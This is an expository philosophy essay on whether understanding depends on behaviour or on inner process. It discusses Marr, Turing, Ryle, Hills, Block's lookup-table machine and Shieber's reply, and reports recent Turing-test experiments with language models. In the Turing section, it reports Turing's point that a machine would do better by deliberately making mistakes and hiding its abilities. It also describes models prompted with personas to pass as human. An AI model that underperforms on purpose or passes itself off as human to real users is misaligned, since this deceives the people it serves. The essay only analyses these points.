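# Can understanding be separated from the algorithms that implement it?

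## What it would mean to separate understanding from an algorithm

People can explain why the moon has phases, follow someone else's explanation of it, and sometimes explain something that nobody has explained before. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have argued since the middle of the twentieth century over whether a computer program could do the same, and which properties of a program would settle the question. In a 2012 essay for *Aeon*, the physicist David Deutsch made the question unusually exact. He called for a theory of knowledge that would define which algorithms can create explanations, so that nobody would have to run them to find out.

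An algorithm is a definite step-by-step procedure, such as the one children learn for long division. To sort algorithms into those that can explain and those that cannot, we need a description of the capacity to explain that does more than describe one procedure that has it. So understanding must be at least slightly separable from the algorithm that implements it. People disagree about how separable it is, and they often have different kinds of separation in mind.

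### One sum, three algorithms

The usual vocabulary comes from the vision scientist David Marr (1982), who held that a full account of any information-processing device needs three levels. The level of computational theory covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device computes it: which symbols stand for the inputs and outputs, and which steps turn one into the other. The level of hardware implementation covers the physical system that carries out those steps.

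Marr's example is a supermarket cash register, which computes addition. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. The register usually uses the algorithm taught in school, which starts from the rightmost digits and carries. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors. Marr also mentions a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to run a standard algorithm that cannot lose at tic-tac-toe.

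A device's input-output function pairs every possible input with an output. This function is only half of Marr's top level. The other half is the reason why addition is the right operation. That reason is part of Marr's theory of the cash register but is not in the register itself, which adds prices correctly without any notion of what a fair bill is.

Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to n, where n is a whole number from 1 to 100, is a task small enough to inspect completely. One program uses a loop. For n = 100, it starts at 1, adds 2, then 3, and so on up to 100, which takes 99 additions. A second program uses the formula n(n+1)/2, so it multiplies 100 by 101 to get 10,100 and halves the result. A third does no arithmetic and prints the hundredth entry in a list of a hundred stored answers. All three print 5,050, and they agree on every other permitted input, so they are three different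 algorithms for the same input-output function.

The loop, the formula and the list agree only because n is limited to 100. For n = 101, the loop and the formula both return 5,151, but the list has no entry. This illustrates Marr's observation that algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Marr and Tomaso Poggio used this fact in their work on how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain did not use the algorithm they had proposed in 1976 but did use roughly their 1979 algorithm, although both were based on the same computational theory. How a system behaves at its limits can therefore be good evidence of which algorithm it uses.

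### Knowing that and knowing why

None of the three programs clearly reflects an understanding of the sum. The stored list is the weakest candidate because it contains only the results, though whoever filled it in may have understood a good deal. The loop follows the meaning of the word "sum", but someone who works through it by hand will learn that the total is 5,050 without learning why it is exactly half of 100 times 101. The formula looks cleverer, but a schoolchild can memorise it in seconds and apply it for years without thinking about it.

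None of the three programs contains the argument that most people would count as understanding. If the numbers from 1 to 100 are written in a row, and again underneath in reverse, each of the hundred columns adds up to 101, so the two rows together come to 10,100 and one row comes to half of that. The formula gives the result of this argument without the reasoning. The best answer seems to be that the formula reflects a little of its discoverer's understanding, but that none of the programs has any understanding on its own.

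Philosophers disagree even about which proofs of the formula explain it. A proof by mathematical induction checks that the formula holds for 1, then shows that if it holds for some n it also holds for n + 1, since n(n+1)/2 plus n + 1 equals (n+1)(n+2)/2. This proof is valid, but Steiner (1999), in *Sum of the first n positive integers*, a post to a logicians' mailing list, doubted that such proofs usually show why a theorem is true, partly because one usually has to have found the theorem before one can prove it this way. On his account, an explanatory proof is one whose idea still works when another object from the same family is substituted. The pairing argument meets this test because it also works for 5, 8, 11, 14, where the outer and inner pairs each sum to 19 and the total is 38. Lange (2013) quotes the opposite opinion, that the inductive proof explains more than a diagram does, and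 remarks that Steiner is the only philosopher he knows of who has backed his verdict on induction with a comprehensive account of mathematical explanation. Evidently, it is hard to judge understanding from a piece of reasoning, even one only two lines long.

The examples support a working definition of understanding as grasping why or how something is so, rather than only knowing that it is so. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* illustrates a closely related contrast with a person who adds 207 and 86 on a calculator instead of working out the sum. That person knows the answer is 293 but has not seen that it had to be 293.

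A person can be told the reason for something and still not understand it. In a case that Grimm adapts from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a young boy asks a fire chief why his family's house burned down, and the chief blames faulty wiring. The boy now knows that faulty wiring caused the fire, but Pritchard denies that he understands why the house burned down, since he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Alison Hills, another philosopher, describes someone who accepts from an authority that eating meat is wrong because farmed animals suffer, but who has no answer when asked about fish.

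Pritchard says that what is missing in these two cases is a conception of how the cause brings about the effect, and Hills says it is an ability to answer neighbouring questions. These diagnoses usually lead to the same verdict about people, because people who have the conception generally have the ability, but they could lead to different verdicts about a machine. The ability shows in behaviour, whereas the conception seems to be something behind the behaviour, and much of the dispute over machine understanding is about which of them understanding really is. Grimm proposes that understanding consists in grasping how things depend on one another, so that one sees which changes would lead to which other changes. That grasp could be interpreted as either a conception or an ability.

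A sense of insight will not settle the question. The philosopher Henk de Regt argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), which summarises his work, points out that conspiracy theories produce this feeling in abundance.

General understanding is the capacity to come to understand things in any field, including things nobody has yet explained. A seven-year-old who has never seen the sum from 1 to 100 doesn't understand that sum but may well have general understanding. A program could store the pairing argument word for word without having this capacity. Deutsch's question is about the general capacity, so either verdict on the summing programs would leave it open.

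The question is also about running programs. An algorithm written on paper understands nothing, so "this algorithm has understanding" is shorthand for saying that a system would have understanding while running it. In a shortened version of his essay on the Oxford Martin School website (2012), Deutsch similarly writes that the person would be the running program and not the computer. His demand that the theory work without running the programs concerns how we find out that an algorithm has the capacity, and does not imply that an idle program understands.

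### Separation from hardware, from one algorithm, and from process

"Understanding is independent of how it is realised" can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

One could separate understanding from hardware, from any particular algorithm, or from process altogether. On the first view, the material does not matter. If a brain understands by carrying out some algorithm, then a chip that carries out the same algorithm also understands, and so would a system of clerks working through it with pencil and paper. On the second view, different algorithms could each produce understanding, just as quicksort and mergesort both put a list in order. On the third view, behaviour alone defines understanding, so anything that behaves in the right way understands, whatever its inner steps.

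This last view draws a distinction that logicians also make. A behavioural, or extensional, property of a program is determined by its input-output function alone, while a process, or intensional, property also depends on how the program computes. "Returns 5,050 when given 100" is behavioural, and "performs 99 additions when given 100" is a process property. *Extensional Collapse Situations I* (2011), a paper on the mathematical meaning of programs, similarly treats whether a program gives any result on input 0 as behavioural, and whether it takes more or fewer than 100 steps there as a matter of process. The paper adds that the boundary depends on the mathematical model one uses. If the judge can time the program, for example, speed becomes part of its behaviour. Anybody who claims that behaviour alone defines understanding therefore needs to say what counts as behaviour.

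One can hold that understanding does not depend on hardware but does depend on process. Someone might think, for example, that working out a sum counts as understanding and copying it from a list does not. For this person, the loop counts whether it runs on a laptop, in Tinkertoys or in pencil, and the stored list does not count on any of them. This position is consistent, so the argument that "silicon can do whatever neurons do, therefore only behaviour matters" is missing a step. The reverse inference is sound, because if behaviour alone defines the capacity, then two systems that behave alike either both have it or both lack it, whatever they are made of and whatever steps they take.

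An intermediate view would accept the loop and the formula as ways of working out the sum but reject the list. Several algorithms would then qualify, but the inner process would still matter. The feature that the qualifying algorithms share would still have to be identified, and counting algorithms will not help much, because it is unclear when two programs implement the same one. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, treats an algorithm as a class of programs that are "essentially" the same, which places algorithms between programs and the functions they compute. He concedes that deciding which programs are essentially the same is subjective. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, go further and argue that no precise relation captures the ordinary idea of two algorithms being the same.

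Blass and colleagues use the example of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. With 48 and 18, the division version takes remainders of 12, 6 and 0, and returns 6. The subtraction version, which is closer to what Euclid wrote, goes from 48 and 18 to 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and stops when both numbers are 6. Mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", though the steps differ and subtraction is slower. Blass and colleagues also describe chains of modifications, each too small to make a new algorithm, that end in a procedure few people would call the same as the first. They conclude that different purposes call for different standards of sameness. The phrase "the same algorithm as the brain's" is therefore too vague to define understanding, and any definition that refers to the process must specify which of its features matter.

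### Defining, testing and deciding

Defining understanding means stating what a system must be like to have it. Testing for understanding means gathering evidence, usually by asking a running system questions. Deciding whether a system has it, in the logician's sense, is much more demanding because it requires an algorithm that takes the text of any program and always returns the correct yes or no in finite time.

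The summing programs show how much a definition, a test and a judgment based on a program's text can differ. A summing program is correct if, for every whole number n from 1 upwards, it returns 1 + 2 + … + n. Trying every n from 1 to 100 is a reasonable test, but the stored list passes it and still fails the definition. A competent reader can prove from the few lines of the loop that it is correct for every n, without running it. But Yanofsky notes that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. An exact definition can therefore exist without a general decision procedure. Useful tests can also exist before a correct definition does, as thermometers gave useful readings long before anyone had a correct theory of heat.

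Deutsch asked for a definition of understanding that applies to an algorithm before anyone runs it. That request does not obviously require a procedure for sorting every possible program, so an objection that rules out the procedure may not rule out the definition. A perfect score on a test would not provide the definition either, unless understanding is just passing the test.

Some philosophers think understanding is just, or nearly just, the ability to do certain things, whatever goes on inside. People often associate this view with the Turing test, in which a judge conversing by text tries to tell a machine from a person. Critics reply that the wrong process, such as looking up stored answers, can produce the right answers, and that the process is part of what understanding is. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other inner states, so on their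 view the inner organisation matters but the material doesn't. Deutsch holds that understanding belongs to a special kind of program that creates new explanations by guessing and then criticising its guesses. The philosopher John Searle and others deny that running any program could be enough for understanding.

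## The view that understanding is what a system can do

Teachers find out whether a pupil understands something by asking questions. They can't see into the pupil's brain and would not know what to look for there. Some philosophers think this practice shows what understanding is. On their view, a pupil who can explain the material, apply it to new cases and deal with objections understands it, and no discovery about the pupil's brain could show otherwise.

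### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing gave this idea its most famous form, although he wrote more about thinking than about understanding. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game for three players. An interrogator, alone in a room, questions a man and a woman to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Both type their answers so that their voices don't give them away. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before.

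Turing proposed the imitation game to replace the question "can machines think?", which he called too meaningless to deserve discussion. He argued that if the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" determined the answer, an opinion poll could settle the matter, which he thought absurd. The game would produce a result. *Turing's Brainchild*, an essay on his proposal, compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which removes any doubt about whether the ball went in.

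Typed questions also separate intellectual capacities from physical ones. Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, but he wanted the interrogator to be able to ask about almost any subject. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds his imaginary player answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing did not comment on the error there, but he later wrote that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. A machine can therefore do better in the game by hiding some of its abilities.

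Turing accepted that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and so lose the imitation game. He considered this a very strong objection, but thought it need not trouble anyone whose machine played well. He therefore took success in the game as a good reason to say that a machine thinks, without concluding that a machine that fails doesn't think.

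Turing's reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson is the part of the paper that bears most directly on understanding. Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that if we can know that a machine thinks only by being that machine, then we can know that another person thinks only by being that person. Hardly anybody accepts this conclusion, and we usually adopt what he called the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

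Turing then pointed out that examiners already play a version of the game, with one player missing, when they use an oral examination to discover whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it like a parrot. He imagined an examination about a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner suggests "a spring day" instead, and the candidate says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate objects that nobody would welcome the comparison. The examiner replies that Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, reminds people of Christmas, which is a winter's day, and that he would surely not mind. The candidate answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

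These questions are hard to prepare for because each one depends on the previous answer. A candidate relying on a memorised commentary on the sonnet would have needed one that discussed Mr Pickwick. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call a machine an "easy contrivance" if it could keep giving answers like these. He took that phrase to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on.

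The reply works well against anyone who insists on feeling a machine's thoughts before crediting it with any. It works less well against someone who trusts other people's answers because other people have similar brains and probably arrive at their answers much as we do. That person can keep the polite convention for humans and still ask how the machine arrives at its answers.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

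The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that intelligence is a disposition, like brittleness but more complex. A glass is brittle if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, on his account, to call people intelligent is to say what they can and would do in various circumstances, not to report a hidden process that accompanies their actions.

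Ryle thought that one good performance is not enough to show understanding. Suppose a drunk chess player makes a move that ruins his opponent's plan. Spectators will attribute the move to luck if he breaks the rules on most other turns, would not repeat the move in the same position and cannot explain why he made it. Ryle thought they were considering what else the player would do, not looking for an inner event that came before the move.

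Ryle also argued more generally that an action can't be intelligent only because the agent first considered the right rule. Considering the rule would itself have to be intelligent, which would require an earlier act of considering, and so on without end. *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016) reports that most philosophers think Carl Ginet refuted this argument in 1975, but the chess example does not depend on it.

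Alison Hills gives a more exact account of understanding why something is so, which *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause* (Morita, 2024) quotes in full. If q is the reason why p, then someone who understands why p believes that p and that q is the reason. In the right sort of circumstances, they can also follow another person's explanation of why p, explain it in their own words, infer p from q, infer a similar conclusion from a similar reason, give q as the explanation of p, and give a similar reason for a similar fact.

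For the sum from 1 to 100, p is that the total is half of 100 times 101, and q is the pairing of the numbers into a hundred columns that each add up to 101. Someone with Hills's abilities can follow this argument, restate it, derive the total from the columns, and give the columns as the reason when asked why the total is what it is. They can also do the same for the series 5, 8, 11, 14. The loop, the formula and the stored list have none of these abilities, because they only return totals. An ability account therefore explains why none of the three programs understands the sum, and we can reach that conclusion without reading their code.

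Applying an explanation to a similar case is often the hardest part. In an example from Morita, Alice reads in a reliable textbook that an ammonia molecule is polar because it is shaped like a three-sided pyramid. A polar molecule has a slightly positive side and a slightly negative side. Alice now knows the cause, but if she learns that a water molecule is bent and cannot infer that it is polar too, she does not understand why ammonia is polar. The philosopher Emily Sullivan had argued that ordinary knowledge already involves the abilities on Hills's list. Morita replies that Alice needed only the ability to recognise a reliable textbook, which does not help her infer that water is polar.

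Hills's definition also requires belief, which is not obviously an ability. Ryle also treated belief as a disposition, so his followers can apply the whole definition to a machine based on what it does. Others may want to know more than that before they agree that a machine believes anything.

All of this concerns understanding one particular thing. General understanding would be the ability to acquire Hills's six abilities for any subject, including subjects that nobody has explained yet. That is still an ability, but it is much harder to test, because examiners usually rely on knowing the answers.

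### Whether it matters how a system does it

If understanding is an ability, whether a system understands does not depend on which algorithm it uses. Turing seems to have had a similar attitude to thinking. He wanted to admit machines that work even if their builders, having used a largely experimental method, cannot satisfactorily describe how. He also noticed that people are less impressed by a machine's achievement once they hear how the machine does it, because any method it uses must be mechanical and they think such a method "rather base". He suspected that this reaction was often a disguised form of the argument from consciousness.

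On this view, the natural way to find out whether a system understands is to test it. Reading its program might help predict the result, but the ability account does not specify which programs will succeed. Similarly, defining a safe bridge as one that carries a certain load is correct but of little use to anyone who has to build one. Deutsch would want more than this, because he wants a theory that identifies the right programs before anybody runs them.

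Even an ability account has to consider where the answers come from. If a person in the next room secretly types a machine's answers, the machine passes the test without having the ability. The ability must belong to the system being tested, which rules out hidden helpers but does not favour one algorithm over another. The account needs no special rule to exclude rote learning, since a student who has memorised the answers to last year's paper will probably fail this year's. However, a machine with a stored reply to every possible question would pass, and this is the critics' best-known counterexample to the ability account.

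Proponents of this view must also specify what "the right sort of circumstances" are. If a program needed a thousand years to explain why the moon has phases, most people would hesitate to say it could explain them. A limit on time or memory rules out some algorithms without requiring a particular one.

Morita comes closest to an explicit argument that process is irrelevant. We judge whether people know something by how they formed the belief, so a lucky guess doesn't count, but we judge whether they understand it by the ability they have acquired. Hills allows that someone can come to understand by luck. The argument seems right about how people acquire understanding, but it leaves open whether the steps they go through when they use that understanding matter. A student might come across the pairing argument by luck and still have to reason through it, whereas a machine might look up the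 result.

### Why tricks should fail

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended Turing's test on more practical grounds. In *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985, Dennett (2004) argued that people underestimate the size of the task of passing it by orders of magnitude. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. If a committee denies a group a parade permit because "they advocated violence", "they" refers to the group. If the reason is that "they feared violence", "they" refers to the committee. The grammar is the same, so a reader has to know something about committees and parades to tell which one "they" means.

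Conversation is full of sentences like these, and an interrogator can change the subject at any time. Dennett also described questioning CYRUS, a program that answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, the American Secretary of State. CYRUS did well on many questions but failed when Dennett asked whether it had ever met a female head of state. He concluded that a program would need wide-ranging abilities to withstand unrestricted questioning, and he thought it unlikely that any computer ever would.

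This is a claim about what is feasible, and one can accept it without defining understanding as an ability. Someone who thinks understanding is a special inner process could agree with Dennett and regard the test as good evidence of that process. But his argument assumes a determined interrogator who can ask anything, and the experiments run so far only partly meet that condition.

### Five minutes with a stranger

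The best-known experiment became public in 2025. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator messaged the human witness and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 rounds with a median length of eight messages.

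Jones and Bergen tested two language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two different prompts. One, the "persona prompt", told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The other gave only minimal instructions to pass as human, along with some background information. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included an older language model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The percentages below are percentages of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

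| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen used ELIZA to check that interrogators could recognise a weak machine, and they usually could. But the interrogators could not reliably pick out the person when the machine was GPT-4.5 or LLaMa with a persona. They chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time, more often than if they had been guessing. Strictly speaking, then, GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from a person. The interrogators were responding to some difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

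The persona had a large effect. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Bergen suggested in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out how to do it.

Whether 36% is a failure depends on the standard. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 without a persona were right 64% of the time, so even this version met the prediction, about 25 years late. But to pass Turing's test, a machine had to make the interrogator go wrong as often as in the game with a man and a woman. The 70% figure was not the criterion for passing, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out.

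Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen also ran a version with fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 alongside LLaMa. They collected 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per game, and GPT-5 also had a pass rate of at least 50%. Speech may be harder for machines than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken dialogue, human judges were correct about 73% of the time.

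In a longer Finnish experiment, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), 36 people questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in games of 30 to 100 minutes. The final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The researchers had expected judges to do better, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs so much from the formal language. But judges who took colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human were right in only 2 of 23 cases. The model also wrote its own persona, after the researchers described the experiment to it and asked it to suggest suitable instructions. Bergen's doubt may therefore not apply to newer models.

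The Finnish result calls for some caution because participants spent part of each game answering questions themselves and, on average, asked only about five. Thirty-six verdicts are also too few to rule out that such judges are right two times out of three. Segersven and Henttonen also had no weak program like ELIZA to show that their judges could spot a machine at all.

A larger problem is that the interrogators in these experiments seldom tested understanding. Of the five-minute games that Jones and Bergen analysed, 61% included small talk and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. GPT-4o scored about the same as ELIZA, although GPT-4o can discuss a sonnet and ELIZA mostly turns people's statements into questions. Giving GPT-4.5 a description of a young person who uses slang doubled its win rate without teaching it to explain anything. The win rate evidently does not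 measure the abilities on Hills's list, and Bergen says it increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

### What, why and what if

A test of understanding can ask questions without requiring a machine to imitate a person. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron, Claassen and de Regt, 2024) treats understanding as an ability to perform certain tasks, and proposes a test that would give people and machines the same kinds of question. "What" questions, at the lowest level, test whether a system can retrieve information. "Why" questions test whether it can arrange information into an explanation. "What if" questions, at the highest level, test whether it can infer how things would differ in other circumstances.

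The proposal fits de Regt's earlier work. According to *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), the influential philosopher of science Carl Hempel had dismissed understanding as a subjective by-product of scientific activity. De Regt focused instead on what scientists can do. As *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises his account, scientists understand a theory if they can reason about its consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation.

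For ammonia, a "what" question might be what shape the molecule has, and a "why" question might be why it is polar. A "what if" question might be whether ammonia would still be polar if the molecule were flat, with the nitrogen atom at the centre of a triangle of hydrogen atoms. A chemistry student can see without calculating anything that it would not be, because the effects of the three bonds would cancel out.

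However, a question's wording does not guarantee the level of understanding it tests. If the answer about flat ammonia is in a textbook, a machine may retrieve it, and the "what if" question then tests no more than a "what" question would. Examiners have the same problem with students, but it is worse with large language models, which are trained on more text than any student has read. A benchmark of this kind therefore needs a steady supply of new questions.

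### What a pass shows

On the ability view, understanding is the ability itself, and there is no deeper fact to discover. A test result is evidence of how a system would do on questions it wasn't asked, so passing a broad and unpredictable set of questions is good evidence of understanding. A five-minute chat covers too little to show more than that the system can hold a short conversation.

Defenders of the test largely accept this. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest in which chatbots took a short version of the test, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, fairly unsubtle questions easily exposed a decade of entrants. In his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), Dennett wrote that Turing had not intended the test for such contests, but he thought Turing would not have regretted this use because it had brought important observations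 to light. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, goes further and argues that the emphasis on fooling people comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, and that a close reading of Turing's paper does not support it.

Defenders of this view might demand new abilities whenever a machine demonstrates the ones they asked for. They can avoid this by saying in advance which abilities matter, as Hills does. A system that defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it, as some language models have done, lacks an ability on her list, however well it converses. An examiner testing the whole list should ideally know the subject, have a few hours, and use an explanation that the system has never seen.

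## The view that the inner process matters

A machine with a stored reply to every possible question would pass any test made up of questions. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used such a machine to argue that behaviour alone cannot make anything intelligent. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, so his argument bears on understanding too.

### The definition Block attacked

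Block wanted to refute the strongest version of the behaviourist definition of intelligence, so he began by improving it. If being intelligent just means passing the Turing test, then a machine that passes by luck is intelligent and one that fails because of a loose cable is not. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass removes this problem, but the verdict still depends on the judges. They may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, or accept a simple one, as many people did with ELIZA. Block therefore removed the judges from the definition and assumed, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can say what makes a reply "sensible" without mentioning intelligence, though he doubted that they could.

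He also replaced the disposition with a capacity, because people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid have the capacity to give sensible answers but are not disposed to. He thus defined intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

This version escapes the standard objections to behaviourism. One is that a perfect actor could show every sign of pain without feeling any. But it is hard to imagine someone who perfectly pretends to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block tries to describe such a case with his machine.

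### A reply for every conversation

Block imagined a test that lasts an hour. People can type only finitely many things in an hour, so a large, well-funded team could in principle list every conversation of that length in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

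In a smaller version, the team writes one reply to each remark the judge might make, then one to each thing the judge might say next, and so on, which produces a tree of possible conversations. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the team would also have to store the timing of every keystroke. Aunt Bertha would presumably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

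The machine has the capacity that the definition requires, but Block thought it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, it does so because a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

Block denies that the intelligence of every program belongs to its programmers. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its puns would be its own, just as our thoughts are our own even though our parents produced us. Block thinks the table machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not because its puns are borrowed. He thinks it would be just as unintelligent if the same table had come together by a cosmic accident and nobody had thought of the puns.

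Psychologism allows that systems unlike us can be intelligent. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and contribute to our journals, but whose minds turn out to work very differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that some kinds of processing lack the necessary "richness", and he admits that he cannot say much about what richness is. So even if he is right that we need to look inside a machine to judge whether it is intelligent, he has not explained what to look for.

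McDermott rejects the comparison with a toaster. If cognitive scientists one day wrote a program that works as a human mind does, an automatic procedure could in principle turn it into a table, much as a compiler speeds up code by working out some results in advance. Nobody would need to invent any replies. McDermott argues that if the program has mental states, we should grant them to this optimised version too, so we cannot simply dismiss the idea that the table is intelligent.

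A compiler could take a program that uses a loop to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, run it for every n up to 100, store the hundred totals and delete the loop. The stored list would give the same answers without performing any additions. Similarly, turning a mind into a table would preserve its replies, but Block and the behaviourists disagree about whether it would also preserve the thinking. Šekrst and Skansi (2021) write in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* that a huge lookup table feels like cheating because its code already contains the results of the real computation, which leaves only routing. This seems true of McDermott's table as well, since any thinking probably happened when the compiler made the table, not when the judge used it.

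### The size of the table

Suppose the judge may type 1,000 characters from a set of 50 letters, digits and punctuation marks. There are 50 possibilities for the first character, 50 × 50 for the first two, and 50^1000, or about 10^1699, for all 1,000. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10^1619 replies. If each atom stored only one, the table could cover inputs of no more than 47 characters, about the length of a short question.

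Most of these inputs are gibberish, and the machine could perhaps answer all the gibberish with "What?". This would save a lot of space, but not nearly enough. On a common estimate, English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are about 2^1000, or 10^301, plausible passages of 1,000 characters. Block estimated that an hour's conversation would require 10^1500 strings, supposing that it contains 100 sentences of 20 words and that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of that length.

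### What a pass shows if the machine has to fit in the universe

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and that passing the Turing Test therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence. He argues that a pass can still be overwhelming evidence of intelligence. His model is the interactive proof, in which a verifier questions a prover until the chance that the prover is bluffing becomes tiny.

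For example, a prover might claim to know that two large networks have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the structures differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row.

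Shieber applies the same reasoning to conversation, by analogy rather than formal proof. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly to only half of all possible sequences of questions. The chance that it will do so for more than three quarters of a random sample of 100 sequences is about 1 in 500, and about 1 in 10^27 for a sample of 1,000. A high enough score is therefore very strong evidence that the machine could also have answered most of the questions it wasn't asked. A machine that relies on memory would have to store those answers too.

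Shieber then estimates the most that any machine could store. He assumes that it can use the entire accessible universe and store one bit in each of the smallest regions that physics seems to allow, about 10^-35 metres across. This gives 10^184 bits, which he generously raises to 10^200. Since each extra character of English roughly doubles the number of plausible questions, a table of that size could cover only about 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech. Even with 10^1200 bits, it would cover no more than five minutes.

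Shieber (2014) later calculated, in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, that the limit is about 37 seconds, or 27 seconds if signals have to cross the machine in time to produce a reply. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

These error rates assume that the judge chooses at random from all possible questions, which human judges do not do. The games that Jones and Bergen ran lasted only five minutes and were full of small talk, so many interrogators probably typed fewer than 670 characters, and a modest table of stock replies might have been enough to answer much of what they typed. Shieber's argument works much better for the determined and unpredictable questioner Dennett had in mind. Even then, it rules out only memorisation, and Shieber says that some other argument might still show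 that the test is insufficient.

### Whether an impossible machine can refute a definition

Block had anticipated the objection about size. His main reply, which does not depend on physics, was that his machine only has to be logically possible. He argued that behaviourists were offering an account of what intelligence is, and such an account has to give the right answer in every case we can coherently describe. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the whole table could fit inside a human head. Shieber answers that, under current physics, a region can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter divides.

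A behaviourist could respond by adding to the definition of intelligence a limit on the system's size. The artificial intelligence researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, and Block reports that Dennett favoured a definition with a condition of this kind. But on that definition, two systems could give the same replies and only one be intelligent, because the other looked its replies up, so anyone who adds the condition has accepted that the inner process matters.

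Block also thought the condition was ambiguous. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might meet it in a short test. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people might not meet it, since our minds may use methods that would explode on longer problems.

Block seems to be right that the size limit is a concession, because Shieber's own amended definition mentions how much the machine stores. Shieber's real achievement is to show that a conversation can provide evidence about this. Size limits may therefore allow the Turing test to provide evidence of understanding, but they do not show that behaviour defines understanding, just as turning litmus red is good evidence that something is an acid but is not what makes it one.

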